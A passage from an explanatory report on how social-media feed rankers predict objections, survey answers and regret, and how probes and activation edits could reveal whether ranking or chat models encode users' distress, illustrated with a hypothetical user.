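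All five inputs that Meta gives for that prediction count how many posts the person has viewed over the past day, week or fortnight, and none describes the post. The inputs for predicting a like, in contrast, include features of the post and the viewer's past likes for the same author and topic. If the five counts dominate the prediction, a high predicted chance of dismissal could mean mainly that Ines has been scrolling a lot lately. It would then be weak evidence about any particular clip, though it might interest a researcher studying overuse.

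Meta also tells users on its page that they can hide a post, report it or choose "Show less". The page lists a prediction for "Show more" but none for these three actions. Facebook may still predict them, because Meta presents the list as a selection. Meta gives no weights on this page or in its description of the main Facebook feed, so a reader can't tell how much a predicted dismissal affects a post's ranking.

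Google engineers gave a similar but less detailed account of YouTube in 2019. The ranking system they described learned from likes and dismissals as well as from clicks and watching. A dismissal is an objection in the sense used here, so YouTube had at least the data it needed to predict one. The system may have changed a great deal since then.

The evidence on TikTok, if anything, suggests that its ranking model does not predict objections. TikTok lets people mark a video "not interested" and tells them that this affects what they see. But an internal document that the New York Times described in 2021 gave a simplified formula with terms for likes, comments, plays and playing time, and none for objections. The full formula may well contain penalties that the simplified one omits, so it would be unwise to conclude that TikTok did not predict objections. Nor is it safe to assume that TikTok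 has four objection heads because X does.

### The formula for "meaningful social interactions"

The industry's best-known value formula, Facebook's, was built around welcome reactions. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning exchanges between people, such as comments and shares. The Wall Street Journal later obtained internal documents showing that a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction 5, and a substantial comment 30, with adjustments for how the two people were connected. Facebook ranked posts partly by how much of this interaction it predicted they would produce.

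The emoji reactions included an angry face, so a user who was angry about a post could add five times as much to the measure as one who liked it.

The formula also included a prediction of how much interaction a post would generate among other people if the viewer shared it, which favoured posts likely to travel through long chains of shares. The Journal reported that Facebook tested removing this prediction for civic and health posts and found that less false content spread. Facebook removed it for those topics in the spring of 2020. According to an internal account, Mark Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend the change if that meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions.

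The downstream term predicted sharing, and it may have been quite accurate. Facebook removed the term, measured what changed, and found that using it had done damage. A lawyer who asked only for predictions of bad reactions would have missed this term.

In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, former Facebook data scientist Solomon Messing judged Twitter's formula to be very similar to Facebook's. According to Bekavac and Mayer's summary of his account, Twitter's 2023 formula weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like, and a reply that drew a response from the post's author 150 times as heavily.

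### What objections miss

People reply to posts they hate, and a predicted reply raises a post's score in X's formula. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 X users in the United States about their personal values. They then compared the posts in each person's "For You" feed with those in the feed of accounts the person had chosen to follow. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with the person's stated values. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), this apparently happened because users engaged more with posts they disagreed with, and the algorithm treated that engagement as interest.

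X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, largely confirmed this in a post included in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait (posts designed to provoke anger), and that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He said X had since fixed the problem by giving the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts. JOPR reads the code as adding 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. Bier also said ragebait had fallen dramatically, but the Engadget writer's own feed did not show this.

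A predicted reply can therefore raise a post's rank even when the reply is likely to be angry. If Ines tends to answer diet jokes with a furious paragraph, the model may predict a high chance that she will reply to the next one and almost no chance that she will report it. An investigator who looked only at the four objection heads would conclude that the model predicted she would be content.

Disagreeing with a post doesn't necessarily harm users, and some people enjoy an argument. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) came closer to asking users how posts affected them. It compared Twitter's ranking with a chronological feed and found that the ranking amplified emotional posts hostile to the other political side, which users said made them feel worse about that side. This finding shows a change in users'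 attitudes towards their opponents, but it doesn't measure users' own distress.

People who regret a post but don't object are even harder to find. Suppose 10,000 people watch the diet clip and 1,500 of them would say the next day that they wished they hadn't. Only 200 tap "not interested", and half of those have no regrets and only dislike the woman's voice. The log then shows objections from 100 of the people who regretted the clip, and the other 1,400 look exactly like satisfied viewers.

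The mistake carries over into the model, because the head for "not interested" is trained on those 1,400 people as cases in which nothing went wrong. It will predict a probability of about 2%, which is correct for taps, but 15% of viewers regretted the clip. Better training would not close this gap. Even a perfectly calibrated head could miss most of the regret, because the training data never labeled it.

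The number of recorded objections also depends on which buttons the app shows. Meta describes its "Show more" prediction as the chance of a click "if the show more/show less options are presented" below the post. Users can't tap an option they never see, and someone who closes the app in disgust may not tap anything first. A company could lower its count of objections without making anybody happier by moving the button into a submenu.

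Reports have the opposite weakness, since people can report things they merely dislike. The 2026 description of X's model lists a single output for reports, whatever the reason. A user who reports a threat and a user who reports a politician she dislikes would both train that output to predict reports from similar users on similar posts. The output might therefore predict reports very accurately but still be a poor guide to which posts hurt anyone.

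A company can find the 1,400 silent viewers only by asking them. X's August code puts a survey, when there is one, in the twelfth slot of the feed.

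## Do companies predict what users will later judge bad?

By 2024, platforms commonly used survey-trained models, which predict how users would answer a question about a post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a day-long workshop with people from seven large platforms, five of which were already using surveys about individual items. Companies mostly predict mild judgements that users make soon after watching, such as whether a video matched their interests, rather than later judgements such as what Ines will think of the diet clip the next morning.

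### From a few answers to a score for everyone

*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives one of the clearest accounts of a model trained on survey responses, which TikTok built to reduce bad experiences in the feed.

TikTok starts by showing users survey questions between videos. One survey asks whether the user liked a recent video, with the options "I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral answer. Another asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok. Users who answer "no" or "only for 18+" then pick a reason, such as the video being sexually suggestive, hateful, violent or disgusting.

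Companies get few survey answers because they don't like to interrupt people and most people ignore the question. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) gives figures from Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The question "Are you satisfied with this video?" appears on about 0.5% of views, and fewer than 2% of those questions get a click. A million views produce about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

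The people who do answer may not be typical. Suppose TikTok shows its question to 10,000 viewers of the diet clip. Of these, 2,000 like filling in surveys and have a 20% chance of answering, while the other 8,000 have a 2% chance. In the first group 10% dislike the clip, and in the second 30% do. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Group | Viewers | Answers | "I don't like it" | Weight per answer | Weighted dislikes |
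|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes surveys | 2,000 | 400 | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Avoids surveys | 8,000 | 160 | 48 | 50 | 2,400 |

Of the 560 raw answers, 88 were dislikes, or about 16%. TikTok's correction weights each answer by the inverse of that person's chance of answering, so an answer from someone with a 2% chance counts 50 times. The weighted total is 2,600 dislikes among 10,000 viewers, or 26%, which is the true rate in the example. TikTok estimates those chances with a second model trained on who answered earlier surveys.

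The correction works only if the reluctant people who answered resemble the reluctant people who didn't. If the clip upset Ines so much that she closed the app before the question appeared, weighting other people's answers may not make up for her missing one.

In training, "I don't like it" counts as 1 and every other answer to the first survey counts as 0. For the second survey, the model has a separate prediction head for each reason for calling a video inappropriate. The inputs describe the user, the video and its author, and the language, region and device are especially useful. The trained model can estimate how likely any user is to give a negative answer about any video, even if that user has never seen a survey.

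TikTok then weights each estimate and adds it to the value formula, alongside the predicted likes and shares. The simplified TikTok formula from 2021 had no such terms. Yu and colleagues don't publish the weights.

After TikTok launched the model, reports fell by 1.75%, dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers calling a video inappropriate by 2.06%. The model was also fairly well calibrated on average. Its predictions that users would call a video sexually suggestive were about 15% too high before the correction and about 2% too high afterwards.

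That average hides a large error in the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely. There, the same predictions were 74% too low before the correction and 46% too low after it. If Ines rarely answers surveys, a low predicted chance that she would object is poor evidence that she wouldn't. An auditor who checked calibration only across all users would miss this error.

The predictions are also weak for individual answers. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means a linear prediction would account for about 4% of the variation in the actual answers. Several platforms added that the same model could predict answers well on topics like cats but poorly on politics.

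The wording of the survey question also limits what a model can learn. Participants told Cunningham and colleagues that people who rate something from 1 to 5 tend to choose 4 or 5. YouTube responded by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". This scale helps a company distinguish good videos from excellent ones, but it is much less useful for identifying videos people wish they had never seen.

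Kuaishou, by contrast, uses its survey answers to train a satisfaction network alongside the main ranking model. This network nudges the main model towards videos that people said they were satisfied with, but the app orders feeds using only the main model's output. In a week-long test, the rate of "dissatisfied" answers fell by 0.65% in one part of the service and 1.13% in another, and watch time rose in both.

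Survey answers influence how Kuaishou ranks videos, but the company could truthfully tell a court that no satisfaction score determined a video's place in the feed. An investigator would need the training records to see how the answers affected the ranking.

### P(Bad for the World)

In the best-documented case, from 2020, Facebook predicted which posts users would judge bad and then decided how much to act on those predictions. It had asked users whether particular posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". In November, its engineers and data scientists posted the results of several experiments on the company's internal network under the title "P(Bad for the World)". Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020) reported the results in the New York Times, in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*.

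The name is statisticians' shorthand for the probability that a user would rate a post as bad for the world, as explained in an opinion piece in The Information.

Survey respondents were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it had reached many people. Some employees said this alarmed them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis that found the pattern especially among the top 1% or 2% of posts by reach.

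The team trained a model to predict which posts users would rate as bad for the world, and moved those posts down the feed. In early tests, people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched how often people opened Facebook, a measure known as sessions. The team wrote in its summary, "The results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions," and gave the decrease as the reason for trying something else.

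In the second experiment, the team demoted a larger set of posts, but each one less strongly. More objectionable posts stayed in people's feeds, and neither sessions nor time spent fell. Facebook approved this version.

A company can weaken a demotion while applying it to more posts. In an invented example, a conspiracy post has a score of 0.40 and a 70% predicted chance of a "bad for the world" rating, and the next post scores 0.30. The first version of the system halves the score of any post with a predicted chance above 60%, so the conspiracy post drops to 0.20 and ranks below the next post. The second version lowers the threshold to 40% but cuts scores by only 15%, so the conspiracy post drops to 0.34 and still ranks above the next post. Because the second version affects more posts, the company could accurately say that it had widened its efforts, even though it demotes the conspiracy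 post less and still predicts a 70% chance of a bad rating.

Joe Osborne, a Facebook spokesman, replied that the company never changes the News Feed "solely" because of the effect on time spent, and that the people talking to the Times had no authority to make decisions. Time spent could still be one reason among several. His reply also does not contradict the team's written summary, which was about sessions and explained why the team changed course.

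So Facebook predicted that users would judge certain posts badly, and the prediction was good enough to achieve the intended reduction, but the team accepted a smaller reduction to get more visits. This is stronger evidence than a weight in a settings file, because an experiment showed what each version did and a document recorded why the team preferred one. It would be stronger still if Roose and colleagues had reported how much sessions fell, because losing 0.01% of visits is a much smaller sacrifice than losing 5%.

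The fall under Facebook's first version might also have been temporary, although nobody outside the company can check. Cunningham and colleagues describe a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer of the usual penalties for clickbait and other low-quality posts. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. Similarly, when YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months.

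The prediction's bearing on users' own welfare is less clear, because "bad for the world" is a judgement about a post's effect on everyone. Ines might say that a conspiracy theory is bad for the world but feel fine after reading it, or call the diet clip harmless and feel worse for a week. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have claimed the company chose the question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the question was partly a convenient way to identify bad content. An internal document described the purpose as reducing "unwanted negative experiences", which is closer to personal harm, but the survey didn't ask about those.

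Facebook's leaders knew by 2018 that users could engage with content they later disliked. Mark Zuckerberg wrote that year that people engage more with content that comes close to breaking the rules, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content."

### Predicting interest and the intention to return

Companies have since published several survey-trained models that raised engagement. In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues found no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helped to keep users, but Meta has now supplied some. Several platforms had already said privately that at least one of their survey models was correlated with long-term retention.

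In January 2026 Meta described a small model that predicts whether users of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, will say a video matches their interests. Each day the app asks a random selection of users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" They answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for who responds, reduces them to yes or no, and trains the model on them.

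The small model takes the main ranking model's existing predictions as inputs, along with some new information about the user and the video. It might learn that a high predicted watch time is weaker evidence of a good survey answer when the predicted chance of a like is low. This design makes sense because thousands of survey answers a day are far too few to train a large network from scratch. It also suggests that ordinary engagement predictions contain some information about how people would answer a survey, even when the main model has no output for predicting those answers.

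Meta had previously used a set of rules to guess users' interests. Users said that 48.3% of the videos those rules picked as matches did match their interests, compared with 63.2% for the new model. The share of real matches that Meta found rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. In a test on more than 10 million users, low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

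Meta says the model outputs the probability that a user is "satisfied" with a video, but the question was about interests. For Ines, satisfaction and interest may differ greatly. If she is preoccupied with her weight, she could truthfully answer that the diet clip matches her interests a great deal. A perfect model would then predict a strong match, and the system would move the clip up.

The score is an input to the final value formula, so it can raise or lower a video's position. But Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, a public explanation updated in June 2026, doesn't mention it. The page lists ten predictions, including the chance that a user will hide a reel or ask to see less like it, and none of them is about survey answers. Meta says these are only "some of the significant predictions", so the list isn't false, but an investigator who relied on it would not know to ask for the survey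 score.

A second Meta model predicts whether people intend to come back. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked users how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and compared this question with two others, one about interests and the other "Was this video worth your time?"

The researchers then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would return the next day. A model using only behaviour and background information was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, but adding the answer about whether the video was worth the person's time left it at 78%.

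Of the three questions, "worth your time" comes closest to measuring regret, but the answers did not improve forecasts of next-day visits. A company that chose its surveys by how well they predict visits would therefore pass over the one most informative about regret. This is an inference from one comparison on one platform, but it gives a commercial reason why a company might never build a predictor of regret, even if nobody there was trying to avoid the knowledge.

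In the live system, the model estimates the chance that a user would say they intend to return. If the estimate is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost. If it is below 0.38, the video loses points in proportion to how far below it falls. Estimates between the two change nothing. Meta set the lower threshold so that about 60% of the videos under it would really have drawn a negative answer, accepting errors in the other 40%. That error rate is tolerable for ranking a feed, but it makes a prediction poor proof of what a particular user thought.

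Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030 percentage points, taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6 points, and reported content fell by 1.36 points. The 2025 version of the paper said the question captured "longer term user intentions". The final version, which Bakhshi and colleagues published in 2026, says more carefully that the results concern return over a short period and do not by themselves establish longer-run value to users.

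People can intend to return and still wish they didn't. Someone who can't stop watching diet clips could truthfully say they are "very likely" to return, and the model would learn to treat that answer as a success.

The difference between these models and P(Bad for the World) may be partly due to how each became public. Meta itself published two models that made people visit more, while the one that made people visit less became public because reporters obtained it. If companies generally publish the survey models that help the business, the public record will make surveys and engagement look more compatible than they are.

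### Clicks that people regret making

A person can also click on a video with some doubt, watch for a while and decide that it was a waste of time. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call the doubt "hesitation" and the unwanted watching that may follow "tolerance". They surveyed users of a Chinese website for software developers. In one survey, 94% said they had hesitated over a recommendation. In another, 59% said they felt frustrated, annoyed or that their time had been wasted when something they spent a long time on turned out to be uninteresting.

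Zou and colleagues' live system changes how a ranking model learns from what people do after they click. It does not predict hesitation before a click, although the paper's title might suggest that. On a Chinese video service with tens of millions of users, the model's training had counted every click as a success. Zou and colleagues relabelled a click as tolerance if the person then watched a smaller percentage of the video than they usually did. One version of the training counted these clicks as failures, and another counted them as weak successes, with less credit the sooner the person stopped watching.

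Over a week, next-day retention rose by as much as 0.67%, while watch time fell. The paper suggests that some of the lost watch time was unwanted. The company could therefore keep users while taking up less of their time, at least in the short run.

The new model still doesn't predict wasted time, but an auditor might be able to derive that prediction by comparing it with the old model. Suppose the old model gives a 10% chance that Ines will click on a video, and the new one, trained to count tolerance as failure, gives a 6% chance that she will click and then watch at least her usual share. If both are calibrated, the 4-percentage-point difference is the chance that she will click and then watch less than her usual share. Zou and colleagues don't make this calculation, and it would require the company to have kept both models.

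Even then, 4% would be a prediction of short viewing, which is only a rough guide to wasted time. People often watch less than their own average because they got what they wanted from the first ten seconds. The method would also miss Ines's problem, because she watches the diet clips to the end and each counts as a full success. Ahmed and colleagues found that regret rose when a session ran longer than the person had intended, which is close to the opposite of giving up early.

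### Problematic use, regret and distress

Facebook's researchers have assembled data that could have trained a model to predict something much closer to harm. For *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed 20,505 American users in May 2018 and matched their answers to four weeks of the company's logs. They counted use as problematic if a person reported both trouble with control or preoccupation and a serious effect on sleep, work, relationships or life in general. They estimated that 3.1% of American users met this definition, which they called broad.

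These people differed from others of the same age and sex, with similar numbers of friends and similarly old accounts. They spent 21.6% more time on Facebook, and more of their sessions fell between midnight and four in the morning. They sent 62.7% more messages, and were 2.6 times as likely to have temporarily deactivated their accounts. The stereotype of the endless scroller did not fit, since they spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed. (This was Facebook in 2018, and a short-video app may well be different.)

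Training a model on surveys requires survey answers matched to logs. Cheng and colleagues used such data to compare groups and to inform new tools for managing time, and they say that the comparisons don't establish cause. They do not report a model that scores individual users.

Such a model would often have misclassified individuals. People with a problem spent more time on Facebook on average, but only by about 0.28 standard deviations. If time spent followed a bell curve in both groups, a randomly chosen person with a problem would have spent longer than a randomly chosen person without one only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Combining many signals would work better, but most flags could still be wrong because the condition is uncommon. Suppose a model caught 70% of the people with a problem and wrongly flagged 20% of everyone else. Out of 10,000 users, it would flag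 217 of the 310 who had a problem and 1,938 who didn't, so about nine out of ten flags would be wrong.

Meta's *Measurement Strategy for Problematic Use* (2021), a set of company notes on another internal study, says that the goal was "not to build a predictive model" but to find a few behaviours associated with self-reported problems. It adds that Meta did not aim to assess anyone clinically or to target the people affected. This is Meta's own account, written when its research was under public attack, but the published study by Cheng and colleagues is consistent with it.

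Ordinary satisfaction surveys may miss harm. In the same study, people who reported problematic use rated their time on Facebook as 9.1% more valuable than other people did. Cheng and colleagues suggest that these users may get real value from the site while relying on it too much. A model trained on questions about value could therefore make its most favourable predictions for some of the people who are struggling most.

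None of the deployed models that Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou describe in these publications predicts regret or a loss of wellbeing. TikTok's comes closest, because it predicts whether a user would say "I don't like it" or call a video inappropriate. TikTok's engineers give harm to users' psychological wellbeing as one reason to limit such videos. But disliking a video is very different from scoring worse on a distress scale three months later. Companies publish only some of what they build, so one of them could have an unpublished model that predicts regret.

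The data to train a model that predicts regret may already exist. Cunningham and colleagues say that some platforms ask people at the start of a session what they thought of the previous one. An answer given the next day is much closer to regret than one given while a video is still playing. Meta also predicts how likely someone is to keep watching reels after opening one. If the app asked Ines at half past midnight how long she meant to stay, the company could compare her answer with that prediction to estimate how far she would overrun, which would be a rough guide to her regret.

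The best-known allegation that Facebook could detect users' distress concerns advertising. In May 2017 The Australian reported that, according to a leaked Facebook document, the company could work out from teenagers' posts, photos and other activity when they felt stressed, anxious or overwhelmed. Facebook replied that it did not offer tools for targeting people by their emotional state. It said that a researcher had done the analysis to help marketers understand how people express themselves, that the data were anonymous and aggregated, and that nobody had used the work to target advertisements. If this account is right, Facebook could describe the moods of teenagers as a group but had not necessarily estimated how any one of them felt.

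## Do models hold information about distress that no output reports?

A model trained only to predict engagement probably holds some information about its users' distress, because distress changes what people do online. Researchers have recovered comparable facts, such as a new baby or a house move, from embeddings built from shopping records. An investigator would care more about whether a ranking model uses such information to order posts, which is harder to find out.

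### Why a mood would help to predict a tap

Suppose Ines's mood drops in March. She starts opening the app after midnight, stops replying to friends and finishes more diet clips than she used to. The ranking model receives no report of her mood, but it will predict her next taps better if it groups her with other users who went through the same change than if it relies on how she behaved in January. Training reinforces any internal number that reduces prediction errors, so some of those numbers may come to track something close to mood.

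Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, describe several image and text models that learned information that their outputs don't report. A model trained only to sort photographs of faces by gender also learned to distinguish races, including races missing from its training data. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, a study by the AI company Anthropic, argue that representing how a person feels helps a language model predict what that person will write next, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one.

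The argument only partly applies to a feed. If sad users and bored users tap the same things at one in the morning, training does not reward the ranking model for distinguishing them. So we should expect the model to hold traces of the behaviour that often accompanies distress, but not of distress that leaves a user's habits unchanged.

### How to train a probe

A researcher looks for such traces by training a probe on the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its outputs. Ines's embedding is one set of activations. In a hypothetical study, the researcher saves the embeddings of 12,000 volunteers one evening and asks them to fill in the K6 distress scale the next day.

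The labels have to come from outside the system. If the researcher labelled everyone who used the app after midnight as distressed, the probe would learn to detect late-night use instead of distress.

The usual probe is a logistic regression,

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*)),

where *h* is a user's embedding, *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in the embedding, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the estimated probability that the user scored 13 or more on the K6. Training changes only *w* and *b*, and the ranking model stays as it was. Researchers prefer a simple probe because a large one might work out distress for itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the ranking model.

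The researcher trains the probe on 9,000 of the volunteers and tests it on the other 3,000. Splitting the data by person is important. If each volunteer contributed ten evenings and the researcher put some of Ines's evenings in each group, the probe could learn to identify her from her taste in music videos and repeat the distress label from her training data.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this sort of memorising. The researcher retrains the probe with random labels in place of the real ones. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. Here the researcher could toss a coin once for each volunteer and label all of that volunteer's evenings with the result. If the probe then predicts the coin tosses with 85% accuracy on evenings it has not seen, it must be recognising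 people, because a coin toss has nothing to do with distress.

This control is less useful once the researcher has split the data properly, since no probe can predict randomly assigned labels for people who weren't in its training data. It can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe for parts of speech scored 74% on random labels, only about 20% below its score on the real ones, even though other tests in the paper suggested that it was unusually selective.

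For a legal dispute, it would be more informative to compare this probe with a second one trained on the raw records that went into the ranking model, such as session times and viewing history. The embedding can't contain anything about Ines that its inputs lack, although it may make the information easier to extract. If the probe on raw records ranks a distressed user above a non-distressed one 70% of the time, and the probe on embeddings does so 74% of the time, then most of what the researcher found was already in the usage log, and Ines's lawyer could obtain it without access to the model.

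A low score wouldn't prove that the information is absent. The network might hold it in a form that a simple probe can't read, or the K6 answers might be too noisy.

### What researchers have read from recommender systems

Some recommenders learn things that nobody labelled for them. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, trained recommenders on records of which films people had rated and which songs they had played, without genre information. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites the recommender's activations as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

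One feature had a correlation of 0.71 with whether a film was a horror film, and others responded to Japanese anime or to *Star Wars*. Across 19 genres, the best feature for each had an average correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the best single unit in the original network. When the researchers trained ordinary probes on genre labels, the average rose to 0.7.

This supports the general argument, because genre helps to predict the next film as mood might help to predict the next tap. But a film's genre is the same for every viewer, while a person's mood changes from week to week and is probably less closely related to what they do next.

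In *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Amazon came closer to reading facts about people. They used 1.8 million purchases by 5,027 American consumers, who had also reported life events in a survey. They counted each person's purchases by category over six months, compressed the counts into 128 numbers, and extracted features with a sparse autoencoder. They had a language model name each feature based on the purchases of the people in whom it was most active. To find new parents, for example, they could then rank everyone by the relevant features, without having trained anything on the survey answers.

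They tested two events, having a baby and moving house. On average, a person who had been through the event ranked above one who hadn't about 72% of the time. The group at the top of the ranking contained 5.3 times as many such people as a random group of the same size would. If 3% of customers had moved house (an invented figure), only about 16% of the top group would be movers. That would be good enough for targeting ads, but Ines's lawyer would be relying on a model that is wrong about five in six of the people in its top group.

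Those embeddings were compressed shopping counts and had not been trained to predict engagement. To see what training adds, Kozaczuk and colleagues also created artificial shoppers with known mixtures of interests. They trained a recommender on the shoppers' purchases and extracted features from it. The features matched the true mixtures with an average similarity of 0.58, against 0.37 for a standard topic model fitted to the raw counts. Training apparently made the shoppers' interests easier to extract, at least with these methods. It might do the same for distress, but the researchers had no labels for distress or regret.

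Amir (2017), in *Quantifying Mental Health from Social Media with Neural User Embeddings*, built embeddings from the past posts of Twitter users, some of whom were known to have depression or post-traumatic stress disorder. The embeddings helped distinguish the users with these conditions from others with similar demographics. But these users wrote posts, and someone who posts about not sleeping reveals far more than someone who only watches videos.

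Neither Amazon's study nor Amir's paired a measure of distress with an embedding trained only on engagement, which is the combination that matters for Ines. *Encoded but Exposed* (Beková and Alves, 2026) cites several other studies in which recommender embeddings revealed users' private attributes, so distress probably leaves some trace too. The size of that trace is unknown.

### Information that a model holds but may not use

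A successful probe shows that someone can decode a fact from the activations, but not that the ranking depends on that fact. For example, a probe might detect Ines's distress only because her embedding records when she uses the app, and the prediction heads might ignore that information.

Researchers also can't reliably judge a property's influence by how easily they can read it. In the film recommender, the probes tracked genre much more closely than the sparse autoencoder's features did. Yet when Klenitskiy and colleagues altered the activations along each kind of direction, the recommendations changed by about the same amount.

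Altering the activations is the further test that an investigator needs. The weights *w* of a trained probe define a direction in the space of embeddings. If zero stands for the average user, the researcher can remove whatever part of Ines's embedding lies along that direction:

*h*′ = *h* − [(*w*·*h*) / (*w*·*w*)] *w*.

The researcher then runs the prediction heads on *h*′ with the same candidate posts and compares the new ranking with the original. In the first example of Ines's feed, the diet clip scored 0.27 and her friend's holiday photo 0.25. Suppose that removing the distress direction lowers the predicted chance that she will finish the clip from 0.62 to 0.48 and changes nothing else. With a weight of 0.5, the clip's score falls by 0.07 to 0.20, below the photo's. In that case, the ranking model was using something connected with distress to put the clip first.

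"Something connected with distress" might still be her age or her late nights, if the direction also encodes those. The researcher should check whether the edit changed the readings of other probes, and should repeat the test with random directions of the same size, because any large enough disturbance will reorder a feed. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) treats intervention as an important test of whether an explanation has found a real mechanism, but warns that the results depend heavily on which layer is edited and how strongly.

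Recommenders respond to such edits. When Klenitskiy and colleagues set the science-fiction feature to a very high value for one user, every film recommended to that user was science fiction. Setting it well below zero for another user removed science fiction entirely. Across all test users, the share of a genre rose steadily with the value of its feature. Moderate edits usually reduced the recommender's accuracy by less than 10%, while large ones could reduce it much more. *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) similarly steered a different type of recommender. In *The Vocabulary Is Already Here* (2026), the effects varied with the feature and the size of the edit.

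If the researcher has to edit Ines's embedding far outside the normal range before the diet clip changes position, the result is weak evidence of how the feed worked on an ordinary night. A null result is also hard to interpret, because the network may hold the same information in several places and the edit may have removed only one copy.

### What chat models infer about the person typing

Researchers have gone further in probing language models for facts about users, partly because anyone can download some of these models. By 2024, researchers had built a prototype dashboard that used probes to show people what a version of Meta's Llama 2 had inferred about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and let them change those inferences. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) reports that probes for demographic traits reached 100% accuracy on introductions the researchers had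 constructed for imaginary users.

That accuracy does not carry over to ordinary conversation. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this type on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. The probes' F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was at least 0.98 out of 1 on similar prompts but about 0.4 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored around 0.7 on that kind of text. A distress probe trained on messages like "I feel hopeless" could easily miss distress in somebody who asks for a very light dinner recipe three nights running.

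The labels in that study were the model's own answers to multiple-choice questions about the user. They suit an investigator who wants to know what the system had inferred about Ines, but they would not settle whether she was distressed, since those answers might have been wrong.

Emotion is even harder to interpret. Sofroniew and colleagues found directions for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, with separate sets for the current speaker and the other party. In one test, a user cheerfully says that a dose of Tylenol has taken all the pain away and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became much more active, although the user sounded just as happy. The activation reflected the danger of the situation, so an auditor who treated it as a measure of the user's mood would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

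The same researchers looked for a direction that tracks a character's emotion continuously, even when the character is talking about something else. Their probe chose among 15 emotions, so guessing would be right about 7% of the time. On dialogues held back from training, the probe was right 71% to 83% of the time in four kinds of scene, and 39% of the time when a character discussed a neutral topic without showing the emotion. But when they ran it over a large collection of ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotion, and the researchers concluded that the probe may have learned quirks of the training dialogues.

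Researchers who studied Claude think its emotion directions mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, and that the model retrieves how somebody felt from the earlier text when needed. If so, a chat model could respond sensibly to a user who has been miserable for a month without holding any lasting representation of that distress for a probe to read. Testing a distress probe on new users from the same dataset would not reveal this problem, so it is worth also testing it on ordinary use.

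A probe can also score very well by detecting wording alone. *TEMPER* (2026) rewrote mathematical problems in emotional language, and a probe on four language models picked out the emotional versions almost perfectly, even against neutral paraphrases. The probe had detected a style of writing, which a calm person could adopt. A more flexible method, which trains a second language model to answer questions in plain English about the first model's activations, has a similar problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that the second model may memorise superficial matches without enough varied training data.

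Chat models do use some of what they infer about users. Holmov and colleagues learned a compact summary of the user from a model's activations, edited it, and wrote it back. In Llama 3.1, edits to the summary changed the model's answers about a user's traits 78% of the time, compared with 21% for edits to the original activations and 13% for random edits. Probes could read the traits about equally well from the summary and the original activations. The summary edits were imprecise, and traits that the researchers had not meant to change also changed 37% of the time. In another experiment, changing the user intention that the model had inferred changed whether it refused a harmful request, even though the request stayed the same.

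### A chatbot that treated susceptible users differently

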